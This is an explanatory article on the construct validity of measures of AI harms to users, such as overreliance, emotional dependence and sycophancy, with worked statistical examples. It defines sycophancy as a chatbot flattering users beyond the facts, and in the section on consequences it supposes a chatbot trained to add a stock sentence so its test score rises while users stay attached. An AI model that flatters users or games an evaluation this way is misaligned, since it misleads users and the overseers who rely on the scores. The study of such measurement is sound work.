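# Construct validity of AI harms to users: overreliance, dependence and sycophancy-driven belief change

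## How a harm to people is turned into a score

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the attribute it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of anxiety, intelligence and other attributes that nobody can observe directly. It is now relevant to AI because researchers and AI companies publish scores for harms that chatbots may do to their users. One such harm is overreliance, which means following an AI system's output when doing so is a mistake. AI dependence covers compulsive use, emotional attachment, or an inability to manage without AI. Sycophancy-driven belief change is a shift in a user's beliefs caused by a system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts warrant.

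Turning a concern about overreliance, dependence or sycophancy-driven belief change into a score takes several steps, and each can go wrong. Whether these terms name quantities, as "blood pressure" does, depends on those steps.

### From a complaint to a release test

The complaint that people rely too much on chatbots covers a student who copies an answer, a programmer who accepts insecure code, and a lonely man who would rather talk to ChatGPT than to his brother. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, calls this loose set of meanings a "background concept". It recommends a process borrowed from the social sciences, in which researchers narrow the concept to an explicit definition, build an instrument that fits the definition, and only then measure. The paper argues that machine-learning researchers often skip the definition, which leaves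 it unclear what their instrument measures.

An explicit definition turns the worry into a construct, an attribute that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from visible signs, called indicators. Anxiety, for example, is a construct, and sweating palms are an indicator of it. An operationalization is the concrete procedure (a questionnaire, a task, a usage log, a grading rubric) that turns the construct into a score. Even in simple cases, an operationalization can miss part of what the construct means. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which set out the idea of construct validity, gives the example of hunger. An experimenter can operationalize an animal's hunger as hours since its last feeding, but if hunger means the body's need for food, this measure leaves out how much energy the animal has spent.

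OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has taken one version of the complaint through every stage of this process. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) narrows it to "emotional reliance", in which a user seems exclusively attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This definition excludes the student and the programmer. That is legitimate as long as the name stays as narrow as the definition, but OpenAI uses its terms inconsistently. An addendum to the system card (the safety report) for its GPT-5 model describes the "Emotional Reliance" test as a check against OpenAI's policies on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment". Reliance, dependence and attachment may not be the same thing. Someone can depend on a bank, for example, without being attached to it. Psychologists use "jingle fallacy" for the mistake of assuming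 that things are the same because they share a name, and "jangle fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that they differ because their names do.

Turning a definition into a scoring procedure may lose part of what the definition contained, as happens with overreliance. Most studies count outcomes, such as how many wrong suggestions a person accepted. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues that such counts cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". Someone who checks a wrong answer carefully and is still fooled gets the same score as someone who never read it. The procedure can also use a different definition from the one stated. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define overreliance as relying on language models beyond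 their warranted capabilities. But when they had three models label 1,339 reports in a database of AI incidents, they told the models to look for people who relied on AI without adequate checking. A person who accepts a correct answer without checking it would count as overreliant under the second wording but not the first. There may be few such people in an incident database, but there are a great many in ordinary use.

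OpenAI estimated that in any one week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. At rates this low, small errors in the detector can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people in a million are truly attached, that the detector catches 450 of them, and that it wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It then flags about 1,450 people, or 0.145%, and more than two-thirds of them are false alarms. That result is close to OpenAI's figure, even though the true share in this example is only 0.05%. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote that compares its detector to a test for a rare disease, but it published no error rates alongside the estimate.

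In the last step, people base claims and policies on the score. The technology newsletter Platformer combined the 0.15% with ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and reported 1.2 million people "developing a potentially unhealthy bond to a chatbot". The multiplication is correct, but the 0.15% is based on conversations that may indicate attachment, which does not establish that people are forming an unhealthy bond. "Developing" also implies a change over time, which an estimate for a single week cannot show. OpenAI made emotional reliance part of the standard safety testing for future models. The testing still covered it in September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a better result than the previous model's on emotional reliance among users under 18.

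### Reliability, correlation and factor analysis

Reliability is the consistency of a measure. A person who fills in the same questionnaire twice in a week should get about the same result, and two raters who grade the same response should agree. Clinicians who graded model responses for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time, but two people choosing between "desirable" and "undesirable" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the raters' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, found that a language model acting as judge matched the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. If chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (83.3 − 50) / (100 − 50), or about 0.67, which is the value they report. On the same assumption, kappa for OpenAI's clinicians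 would be only 0.42 to 0.54.

A measure can be highly reliable without being valid. For example, a log of hours spent on ChatGPT is almost perfectly consistent but may be a poor indicator of how attached the user is.

A correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two scores rise and fall together. For adults' height and weight it is clearly positive, and for height and telephone number it should be about 0. Its square gives the share of the variation in one score that the other can account for. Cronbach and Meehl used this to put rough limits on validity. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation (.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that calls for some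 inventiveness, 36% is a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity. That share therefore lies between 36% and 84%.

Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many items. Each item's loading measures how strongly it is related to a factor. If four questionnaire items each load .8 on a single factor, every pair of them should correlate .64 (.8 × .8). If two of them actually correlate .85, they share something the factor doesn't account for, perhaps only similar wording. Fit indices summarize the gaps between the correlations a model implies and those in the data. Two common ones are the comparative fit index (CFI), which approaches 1 as fit improves, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which approaches 0. Researchers often want a CFI above about .95 and an RMSEA below about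 .06, though they disagree about these cut-offs.

A factor model can fit the data well without showing what the factor is. Cronbach and Meehl imagined an intelligence test with seven parts. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities correlate with one another, while reaction time, line bisection and a test of touch do not, so the investigator concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. But a block puzzle explained entirely in mime then loads strongly on the same factor, so the name was wrong, even though the earlier correlations have not changed.

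### Validity as an argument

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint handbook of three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME), rejects the phrase "the validity of the test". Evidence can support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, and it may support one interpretation of a score but not another. The argument for an interpretation draws on several kinds of evidence.

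Evidence about content concerns whether a questionnaire's items cover the definition. If all ten items in a questionnaire on emotional reliance are about hours of use, it leaves out the damage to relationships and obligations, a flaw psychologists call construct underrepresentation. If translators score high because they work in ChatGPT all day, the score contains construct-irrelevant variance, which is variation caused by something other than emotional reliance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the same two risks in trials of AI's effects on people. An outcome may cover only the part of a task that AI makes easier, or a score may rise because AI text is fluent or long. Evidence about internal structure concerns whether the items group together as the definition implies, which is usually tested with factor analysis. The handbook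 also includes evidence about how people, or judges, arrive at their answers.

The most important evidence is usually how a measure relates to other measures. This includes whether it agrees with measures of the same construct and is distinct from measures of different ones. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a proposed test of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation alone would fit a test of academic ambition just as well. But the test also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with the drop in mental efficiency under painful electric shock, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. It shows almost no relation to social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. No single correlation is enough to show what the test measures, and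 the near-zero ones are as informative as the rest.

Sources disagree about when the consequences of using a measure bear on its validity. Wallach and colleagues count a measure's social effects, intended or not, as a full line of evidence about its validity. The handbook counts a bad consequence only when it results from a fault in what the score captures. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to do well on an emotional reliance test, and the chatbot learns to add a sentence about calling a friend to every reply. If users merely find this irritating, that is a drawback of the policy. But if the score rises while users stay as attached as before, the consequence reveals a defect in the score. The handbook's stricter rule seems more useful here because it separates what a score means from whether to use it.

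### The nomological network

This evidence can support or weaken an interpretation of a score only if somebody has said what to expect. Cronbach and Meehl called the set of expectations a nomological network. Trochim, in *The Nomological Network*, traces "nomological" to the Greek for "lawful". The network links constructs to one another and to things people can observe, and it links those observations to one another. For a construct to be acceptable in science, some of the links must reach observations. A construct gets its meaning from its position in the network, so learning more about a construct such as anxiety means adding links or making existing ones more exact.

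A small network for emotional reliance might predict that people with high scores feel distress during an outage, turn down invitations in order to keep chatting, and find it hard to cut back. It might also include the claim that loneliness makes reliance more likely but is distinct from it. If the outage produces no distress, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study was flawed. The result alone does not show which is correct. An investigator who keeps the test and changes the theory has in effect redefined the construct, and needs to collect new data to test the new version.

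The network also has to be explicit enough for others to reject it. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test fails and the second that it works. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test their measures against such networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

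The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends a rival causal account with a simpler requirement: a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers nomological networks for large language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. That reason is much weaker when the subject is a person. A user's attachment to a chatbot is plausibly a real state with real effects, and researchers can ask directly whether the score changes when the attachment does.

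### Causes and ingredients

The causal account suits reflective constructs better than formative ones. A reflective construct causes its indicators, as anxiety causes sweaty palms and poor sleep, whereas a formative construct consists of its indicators. Socioeconomic status, for instance, combines income, education and occupation. A pay rise changes a person's status, but no hidden status caused the pay rise. Wallach and colleagues make the same distinction, without using these names, when they require a definition to specify whether a concept causes the observable things or is defined by them.

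Which evidence is relevant depends on whether the construct is reflective or formative. The items of a reflective construct should correlate because they have a common cause, and dropping one of ten usually matters little. The items of a formative construct need not correlate, and dropping one changes what the score means. Low correlations among the items would therefore count against an emotional reliance scale if reliance is a single disposition that produces distress, neglected friends and missed work, but not if "emotional reliance" is just a convenient heading for those three problems.

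Many AI safety scores are composites of this second sort, whatever their names suggest. HELM Safety, a widely known evaluation suite, averages results from five benchmarks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of one of those benchmarks, notes that models with equal totals can differ sharply on a specific behaviour. A model that scores 80 on all five has the same mean as one that scores 100 on four and 0 on the fifth. The average can be a useful summary, but it cannot show which model is safer in any given respect, and there may be no single attribute called safety for it to measure.

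### Scores of people and scores of models

A human-side harm is a harmful change in a user's beliefs, skills, conduct or wellbeing. A model-side score is a grade for an AI system's responses. The two often share a name. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users were emotionally attached, and it also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations that indicate emotional reliance. Automated graders rated the new GPT-5 model 97% compliant with the desired behaviour, against 50% for the previous version. This is a large change in the model's responses, but OpenAI gave no earlier estimate of attached users, so the results do not show whether anyone became less attached. For its newer model, OpenAI warns that the under-18 scores come from deliberately hard cases and are not estimates of how often such behaviour occurs in typical use.

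ImpactBench extends the practice to "impact on humans" in general. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues applied 809 metrics to ten models in 48,540 conversations, and found that the models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. A language model played the user in every conversation, and another model judged the transcripts. Experts reviewed a sample, but their agreement with the judge is about whether a behaviour occurred. The score includes no measure of any person's wellbeing. Simulated conversations are useful because they are quick and repeatable, and they put nobody at risk before a model's release. However, the team writes that such evaluation must ultimately relate model behaviour to validated human outcomes.

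Measuring people directly takes longer. In a trial by the MIT Media Lab, nearly 1,000 participants used ChatGPT over four weeks and reported their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Self-reports are imperfect, since people may not notice a dependence or may not want to admit it, but they do describe the people being studied.

A score for a model's replies can stand in for harm to users only to the extent that the two are linked, and that link has to be tested. In an example OpenAI published of the behaviour it wants, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model answers warmly, praises human company, and ends by asking what makes their conversations feel easier than talking to people. A grader could reasonably mark that reply as compliant, but it also gives the user a reason to keep typing. Only a study of users could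 establish whether replies like it weaken or strengthen the attachment.

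## Convergent and discriminant validity

Suppose that people who score high on a questionnaire about overreliance also score high on one about AI dependence. The two problems may tend to occur together, both questionnaires may measure the same problem, or some people may agree with almost any questionnaire statement. A single correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers therefore look for convergent validity, evidence that different measures of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity, evidence that measures of different constructs are distinguishable.

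### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced both terms and a table of correlations for checking both kinds of validity. In *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Trochim describes the table as partly an attempt to provide the practical method that the nomological network lacked.

Campbell and Fiske start from the observation that every score reflects both a trait and a method. A person's score on an anxiety questionnaire depends on how anxious they are, but also on how they tend to fill in questionnaires. Method variance is the part of the score that comes from the method, and it can make two scores agree even when they have no construct in common. To separate trait from method, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate every score with every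 other. Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for the resulting matrix:

- Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
- They should correlate more highly than measures that share neither a trait nor a method.
- They should also correlate more highly than measures of different traits that share a method.
- The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever methods are used.

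Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the other three is evidence of discriminant validity. Validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible, such as a questionnaire and an observer's record. Two versions of the same questionnaire will usually agree, but Campbell and Fiske count that as reliability.

When Campbell and Fiske applied the criteria to published data, most measures did badly. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with the ratings of honesty, but only .13 with the test's measure of courtesy. Children who thought well of a classmate apparently rated that classmate highly on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect.

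A test of "social intelligence" failed in another way, because its data gave no evidence that social intelligence is a separate ability. Three of its parts (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognizing other people's mental states) correlated only .23 to .31 with one another, and each correlated at least as highly (.31 to .48) with the matching part of an ordinary test of mental ability.

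The best results came from a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who were rated on 22 traits by staff, teammates and themselves. For assertiveness, teammthe ratings correlated .71 with staff ratings and .46 with self-ratings. Both correlations were higher than those between assertiveness and the other traits in a five-trait sample of the matrix. For "unshakable poise", the same two correlations were only .20 and .14. Campbell and Fiske thought these results were typical of the best that could be achieved with personality ratings at the time.

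### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Researchers measure overreliance (O) and dependence (D), each by questionnaire (q) and by behaviour (b). The behavioural measure of overreliance is the share of wrong AI answers a person accepts in a task. For dependence, it is how often they open a chatbot during a week they have agreed to spend without one. Reliabilities are in parentheses.

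| | Oq | Dq | Ob | Db |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oq** (overreliance, questionnaire) | (.80) | | | |
| **Dq** (dependence, questionnaire) | .65 | (.85) | | |
| **Ob** (overreliance, behaviour) | .25 | .18 | (.50) | |
| **Db** (dependence, behaviour) | .20 | .30 | .15 | (.50) |

The two measures of overreliance correlate .25 and the two measures of dependence .30. Both correlations are above zero but low for measures meant to capture the same construct. They are slightly higher than the correlations between scores that share neither a construct nor a method (.20 and .18), so the measures narrowly meet the second criterion. They clearly fail the third, because the two questionnaires correlate .65. A person's answers about overreliance predict their answers about dependence much better than they predict whether the person accepts wrong answers from an AI. The fourth criterion does not apply,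 because with only two constructs there is no pattern of correlations to compare.

Campbell and Fiske estimate the effect of a shared method by comparing correlations between different traits when the method is the same and when it differs. The correlation is .65 when both traits are measured by questionnaire, much higher than the average of .19 when the methods differ. The behavioural measures show no such gap (.15 against .19), perhaps because a laboratory task and a usage log are hardly the same method.

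If the researchers had used only questionnaires, they might have taken the .65 as evidence that overreliance leads to dependence. Campbell and Fiske describe a similar problem in a study of attitudes to authority. In interviews, people's attitudes to their father and to their boss correlated .64, which could have looked like evidence of a general attitude to authority. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlations were .19 and .08.

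The failure in the invented example does not prove that overreliance and dependence are the same thing. The correlation between the constructs themselves can be roughly estimated if the questionnaires and the behavioural measures share no method variance. Dividing the product of the two correlations across constructs and methods (.20 × .18) by the product of the two same-construct correlations (.25 × .30), then taking the square root, gives about .69. The division cancels out how closely each score tracks its construct. A correlation of .69 would be a strong relationship between two distinct constructs, but the estimate depends on four small correlations, and modest sampling errors in any of them would change it considerably. The matrix gives good grounds for distrusting the questionnaires but does not settle whether the constructs are distinct.

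Whether something counts as method or trait depends on the researcher's purpose. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with every statement, is a nuisance to someone measuring dependence. Another researcher may want to measure it, for instance to find out whether acquiescent people defer more to chatbots.

### Correcting for measurement error

Random error makes correlations look smaller than they are. If two scales are noisy, their scores will correlate less than the attributes behind them, and the scales will look more distinct than they should. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

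corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

For the two questionnaires, this gives .65 / √(.80 × .85) ≈ .65 / .82, or about .79, the correlation we would expect if the measures had no random error.

The correction depends on good estimates of reliability. The most common estimate is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items in a scale and with how strongly they correlate. Alpha assumes that every item reflects the construct equally well. When that is false, alpha tends to be too low, which makes the corrected correlation too high. Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters (2025), in *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales*, give an example in which the true correlation is .80 and the observed one is .618. Correcting with the right reliabilities recovers .80, while correcting with alpha gives .81. The error is trivial here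 but can be much larger. When reliability estimates are very low, the formula can even produce impossible values, such as 1.08 for an observed correlation of .65 and two reliabilities of .60.

Spearman's formula removes random error but not method variance. If some people exaggerate on every questionnaire, their exaggeration is consistent, so it counts towards reliability and remains in the corrected figure. After correction, the two questionnaires in the invented matrix still correlate .79, although they measure different constructs. The two measures of overreliance correlate .40, the two measures of dependence .46, and the two behavioural measures .30. Measures of different constructs by different methods correlate .32 and .28. The low reliability of the behavioural measures therefore cannot explain the gap between the questionnaires' correlation and the others.

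Campbell and Fiske did not correct their correlations for random error and had no formal test of whether one was larger than another. Statisticians later built models that split each score into trait, method and error, but the fullest of these models often fail to produce a usable solution, even with simulated data designed to suit them. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise that uses several items for each combination of trait and method to estimate correlations free of random error, then tests statistically whether the data meet the 1959 criteria. This approach keeps the simple logic of the matrix but still requires data collected by more than one method.

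### Two rules that disagree

Most studies use a single questionnaire session, which can't provide the data for a full matrix. There are several rules for judging discriminant validity from such data, and two popular ones lead to opposite conclusions about the invented questionnaires.

The table gives reliabilities of .80 for overreliance and .85 for dependence, and a correlation of .65 between the two questionnaires. If each questionnaire has four items of about equal quality, these figures are consistent with average correlations of .50 among the overreliance items, .59 among the dependence items, and .43 between items from different questionnaires.

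The Fornell-Larcker test requires each scale's average variance extracted to exceed the squared correlation between the factors. The average variance extracted is the mean of a scale's squared factor loadings, or the average share of an item's variance that comes from the factor. If a scale's items load equally on its factor, this equals the average correlation between the items, which is .50 for overreliance and .59 for dependence. Both values are below the squared correlation of .62 (.79²), so the questionnaires fail the test.

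The heterotrait-monotrait ratio divides the average correlation between items from different scales by the geometric mean of the average correlations within each scale. Here it is .43 / √(.50 × .59), or .79. This is below .85, a common cut-off, so the questionnaires pass this test of discriminant validity.

The value .79 appears in both calculations because, as Rönkkö and Cho (2022) prove in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio is algebraically the same as Spearman's corrected correlation when one particular version of alpha is used as the reliability. They consider the ratio's name misleading because it suggests a link with Campbell and Fiske's matrix, although the ratio needs only one method.

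Both rules therefore give the same correlation but compare it with different thresholds. The heterotrait-monotrait threshold is fixed, while Fornell and Larcker's depends on the quality of individual items. Their test removes random error from the correlation between the factors but leaves it in the items, so noisy items make the test harder to pass. In the example, the factor correlation would have to be below .71 (the square root of .50). If every item had a loading of .80, the average variance extracted would be .64 and the questionnaires would pass, although the relationship between overreliance and dependence would be the same.

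Rönkkö and Cho show that the test can fail one pair of scales and pass another pair that is more highly correlated. Scales whose items all load .72 fail when their factors correlate .75, but scales whose items all load .92 pass even when their factors correlate .91. In simulations with 1,000 respondents and items of very uneven quality, the test flagged a problem almost 99% of the time when the true correlation was only .70.

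In practice the test rarely detects a problem, because researchers often apply it wrongly. The most common mistake is to square the uncorrected correlation. In the invented example, this gives .42 (.65 squared), and both questionnaires pass easily. Pieters and colleagues report that the article behind the test has more than 70,000 citations, and conclude that researchers should stop using the test for this purpose. They suggest the reliability of the whole scale as a better standard than the quality of its average item.

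The heterotrait-monotrait ratio also has weaknesses. It assumes that all of a scale's items are equally good, and in Rönkkö and Cho's simulations with uneven items, it averaged .99 when the true correlation was .90. They recommend estimating the correlation between the factors with confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies beforehand which items belong to which factor. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval then indicates how serious any problem with discriminant validity is. Below .80 there is no evidence of a problem, from .80 to .90 the problem is marginal, from .90 to 1 moderate, and at 1 or above severe. If the interval for the invented questionnaires ran from .72 to .86, the problem would be marginal. Researchers could probably treat the scales as distinct, but they should report the high correlation and discuss its cause.

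This is the most sensible of the rules for data from a single method, because it corrects for random error, allows for sampling error and gives a degree of discriminant validity instead of a pass or fail. But it shares the others' main limitation, which is that it cannot determine how much of the .79 comes from measuring both constructs with questionnaires.

Rönkkö and Cho also warn against applying their own cut-offs mechanically. Biological sex and gender identity may correlate above .99 in a population and still be different things, with different causes and consequences. Conversely, if one thermometer worked only above freezing and another only below, their readings would correlate only about .45, although both measure temperature. When a correlation is too high, Rönkkö and Cho advise researchers to check whether the two definitions overlap, then whether the statistical model is wrong,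 and only then to collect different data.

### Prediction and experiment

Two measures may also differ in what they predict. A measure has incremental validity if it improves the prediction of an outcome beyond what other measures achieve. The publisher PLOS gives the example that people eat more ice cream on days when more people drown, but only because both are more common in hot weather. Once the temperature is known, ice cream consumption doesn't improve the prediction of drownings.

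Researchers usually test incremental validity with a regression, which estimates how much each score contributes when the others are held constant. If overreliance scores still predict missed deadlines after controlling for dependence, overreliance seems to be a separate construct. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that this inference is often wrong because the regression ignores measurement error.

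Suppose, in another invented case, that dependence causes missed deadlines, with a true correlation of .50, and that overreliance has no effect of its own. The two constructs correlate .79, the questionnaires have the same reliabilities as before, and missed deadlines are recorded without error. A regression of missed deadlines on the two questionnaire scores would still give overreliance a standardized weight of about .09. Because the dependence score is imperfect, controlling for it only partly controls for dependence itself, and the overreliance score reflects some of what remains. A larger sample makes this false effect more likely to be statistically significant, and with 5,000 participants it almost always would be. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations, the rate of false positives sometimes approached 100%. In this example, a model that corrects both scores for unreliability would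 reduce the weight to zero.

Different correlations with a third variable are also useful evidence that two constructs are distinct. If loneliness correlates .50 with dependence but only .05 with overreliance, dependence and overreliance are unlikely to be the same construct. Pieters and colleagues count this as indirect support, which complements an estimate of the correlation between the two constructs but does not replace it.

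An experiment can provide stronger evidence that two constructs are distinct by changing one and leaving the other alone. Suppose that a warning about a chatbot's error rate reduces the share of wrong answers people accept from 40% to 25%, but doesn't change how often they open the chatbot when they have agreed not to. That would suggest that overreliance and dependence can change separately, even if they are highly correlated in everyday life.

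One such experiment is not enough, because the measure of dependence may be too crude to detect a change. A second experiment should therefore try to change dependence without changing overreliance, perhaps by helping people find company elsewhere in the evenings. If it succeeds, each measure will have detected a change in one of the experiments, and insensitivity will no longer be a good explanation. Researchers should also compare the sizes of the effects directly, because a significant effect on one measure and a non-significant effect on the other may differ only by chance. Behavioural outcomes are preferable to questionnaires, since participants who have just read a warning may guess which answers the researcher hopes for.

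### Evidence that does not establish distinctness

High alpha is commonly reported as evidence, but it does little to show whether two constructs are distinct. If a researcher splits an eight-item anxiety scale, whose items all correlate .50, into two four-item scales called "worry" and "unease", each has an alpha of .80. The two scales also correlate .80 with each other, which rises to 1 after correction for attenuation, so both are reliable but they measure the same thing. *Validity in Psychological Tests* cites a 2017 review by Flake and colleagues, which found that reliability is often the only evidence researchers offer for construct validity.

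Good model fit does not establish discriminant validity, because a two-factor model can fit very well even when its factors are almost identical. Arias et al. (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, gave 610 people an established scale measuring beliefs about whether intelligence can change. A one-factor model fitted only moderately (CFI .93), while a model with separate factors for the positively and negatively worded items fitted almost perfectly (CFI above .99, RMSEA .03). But the two factors correlated at .94. A researcher who looked only at the fit indices might have concluded that the scale measured two constructs, "belief in change" and "belief in fixity", when the factors differed largely in the wording of their items.

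Comparing the fit of two models has a similar weakness. Rönkkö and Cho found 73 articles in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* from 2013 to 2016 that assessed discriminant validity, and 43 of them tested whether merging factors made the model fit worse. A significantly worse fit shows only that the correlation between the factors is not exactly 1, so in a large enough sample the test will separate factors that correlate at .98.

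Known-groups evidence shows that a measure gives different scores to groups or conditions that researchers expect to differ. Suppose that people who have sought help for their chatbot use score much higher on a dependence questionnaire than other users do. This supports the questionnaire, since a measure of dependence should separate these groups. But the people who sought help would probably also score higher on measures of loneliness, low mood and overreliance, so the result does not show that the questionnaire measures dependence rather than one of these. The same limitation applies to a test that separates a deliberately flattering chatbot from an ordinary one. Known-groups evidence helps show that two constructs are distinct only when researchers give the groups measures of both and the groups differ on one but not the other.

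### A scale that measured nothing

In 2017 Andrew Maul showed how little the usual statistics can establish. In the first of three studies, which Arias et al. describe, he took a scale about whether intelligence can change and replaced "intelligence" with the nonsense word "gavagai". About 400 people rated statements such as "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". Alpha was .91, and two correlated factors explained 99% of the variance the items had in common. The scores correlated .41 with the original scale and weakly with two personality traits.

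Part of each sentence in the first study still made sense, so Maul removed more of the meaning in the next two. The second study used scrambled Latin placeholder text, and the third used items with no statement, only a number. Alpha was .96 in both, and a single factor explained 92% and 98% of the common variance, respectively. Maul concluded that researchers should expect high reliability and a good factor model from survey data by default, and that these results are not evidence that a questionnaire measures anything.

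Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, think this goes too far. Researchers often have to drop or rewrite many items before a scale behaves well, so good results are not automatic. They argue that Maul's items did well because they were interchangeable. Someone who takes "gavagai" to mean "cheerful" can answer every item consistently on that basis, and someone else can do the same with "clever". Alpha and factor analysis depend only on the correlations among answers, which will be high when people answer near-identical questions in near-identical ways. Rhemtulla and colleagues would have been much more troubled if items drawn at random from different existing scales had produced the same result.

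Arias et al. tested this explanation by repeating the first study and asking participants what they took "gavagai" to mean. About 81% had given it a meaning. Among those who read it as intelligence, alpha was .97 and scores correlated at .94 with the real intelligence scale. Among those who gave it no meaning, alpha was .55 and the correlation was .21. The nonsense scale therefore did measure something for most people, though not the same thing for everyone.

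That explanation works less well for items with no recognizable words. In a second study, 548 people rated how accurately seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. Alpha was .89 and a one-factor model fitted almost perfectly (CFI .99, RMSEA .02). A real extraversion scale fitted much worse (CFI .85, RMSEA .15). Seven meaningful items on unrelated subjects showed no common factor, as Rhemtulla and colleagues would predict. Further analysis suggested that what looked like a single trait in the invented adjectives came from three groups of people who used the response scale differently: some chose the midpoint, some rejected everything, and some answered more or less at random.

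These results support a narrower conclusion than Maul's, which is that reliability and model fit can expose a bad set of items but cannot show what a good set measures. Maul's critics accept much of the practical lesson. Rhemtulla and colleagues want researchers to find out how people arrive at their answers and to add behavioural measures to self-reports. Torres Irribarra (2017), in *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined*, argues that if researchers abandon a single routine for all surveys, they also need to consider what each survey is for.

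Questionnaires about AI use can have the same problem, even though their items use real words. One person may take "I rely on AI too much" to mean trusting wrong answers, another spending whole evenings with a chatbot, and a third no longer being able to write a letter unaided. Ten slightly different versions of that sentence would probably have an alpha above .90, but the average score would combine three different complaints.

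## Redundant and misnamed constructs in psychology

In 1904 Edward Thorndike warned of the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. Truman Kelley's *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927) added the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two things are different because their names differ. Kelley's example was intelligence and achievement, which schools tested separately although the tests overlapped heavily.

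Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, is a clear case of jingle. Psychologists measure it with two kinds of test. In an n-back test, people watch a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter a set number of steps earlier. In a complex span test, they memorize a series of letters and do a short distracting task, such as a sum, after each. Burgoyne et al. (2025) report strong evidence that the two kinds of test measure separable abilities, and advise researchers not to use them interchangeably. N-back tests reflect how well people update what they are holding in mind, while complex span tests reflect how much they can hold. If one study found that poor sleep harms "working memory" and another found no effect, the results might not conflict if the studies used different tests.

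Jingle can also mislead researchers about how constructs are related. Flake and Fried (2020), in *Measurement Schmeasurement*, cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which the correlation between loneliness and extraversion ranged from −.44 to −.19 depending on the scales used. The two constructs therefore share 19% of their variation on one choice of scales and 4% on another.

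Job satisfaction (how much people like their job) and organizational commitment (how attached they are to their employer) are a likely case of jangle. The definitions differ, and someone could plausibly like the work and despise the company. But in *The problem of empirical redundancy of constructs in organizational research*, Le, Schmidt and colleagues (2010) surveyed 292 employees on two occasions and estimated a correlation of .91 between the two constructs. Both were also related in similar ways to employees' general tendencies towards positive and negative feelings. An employer that surveys its staff on both may therefore learn little more than it would from surveying them on one.

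### Measures that nobody reuses

Construct proliferation is the growth in named constructs, many of them redundant with existing ones. In *A Fragmented Field*, Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) measured this growth by combining about 30 years of data from two American Psychological Association databases, PsycTests (a catalogue of tests) and PsycInfo (an index of the research literature). They found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures each year and use most measures very few times. The field has become more fragmented over time rather than moving towards a common set of measures.

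Four of the same researchers had described the pattern two years earlier in *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2023). The paper reports that researchers use most measures only once or twice, and compares measures to toothbrushes because psychologists don't want to use anyone else's. It attributes this to researchers promoting their own brands and to a literature so large that a reusable measure is hard to find.

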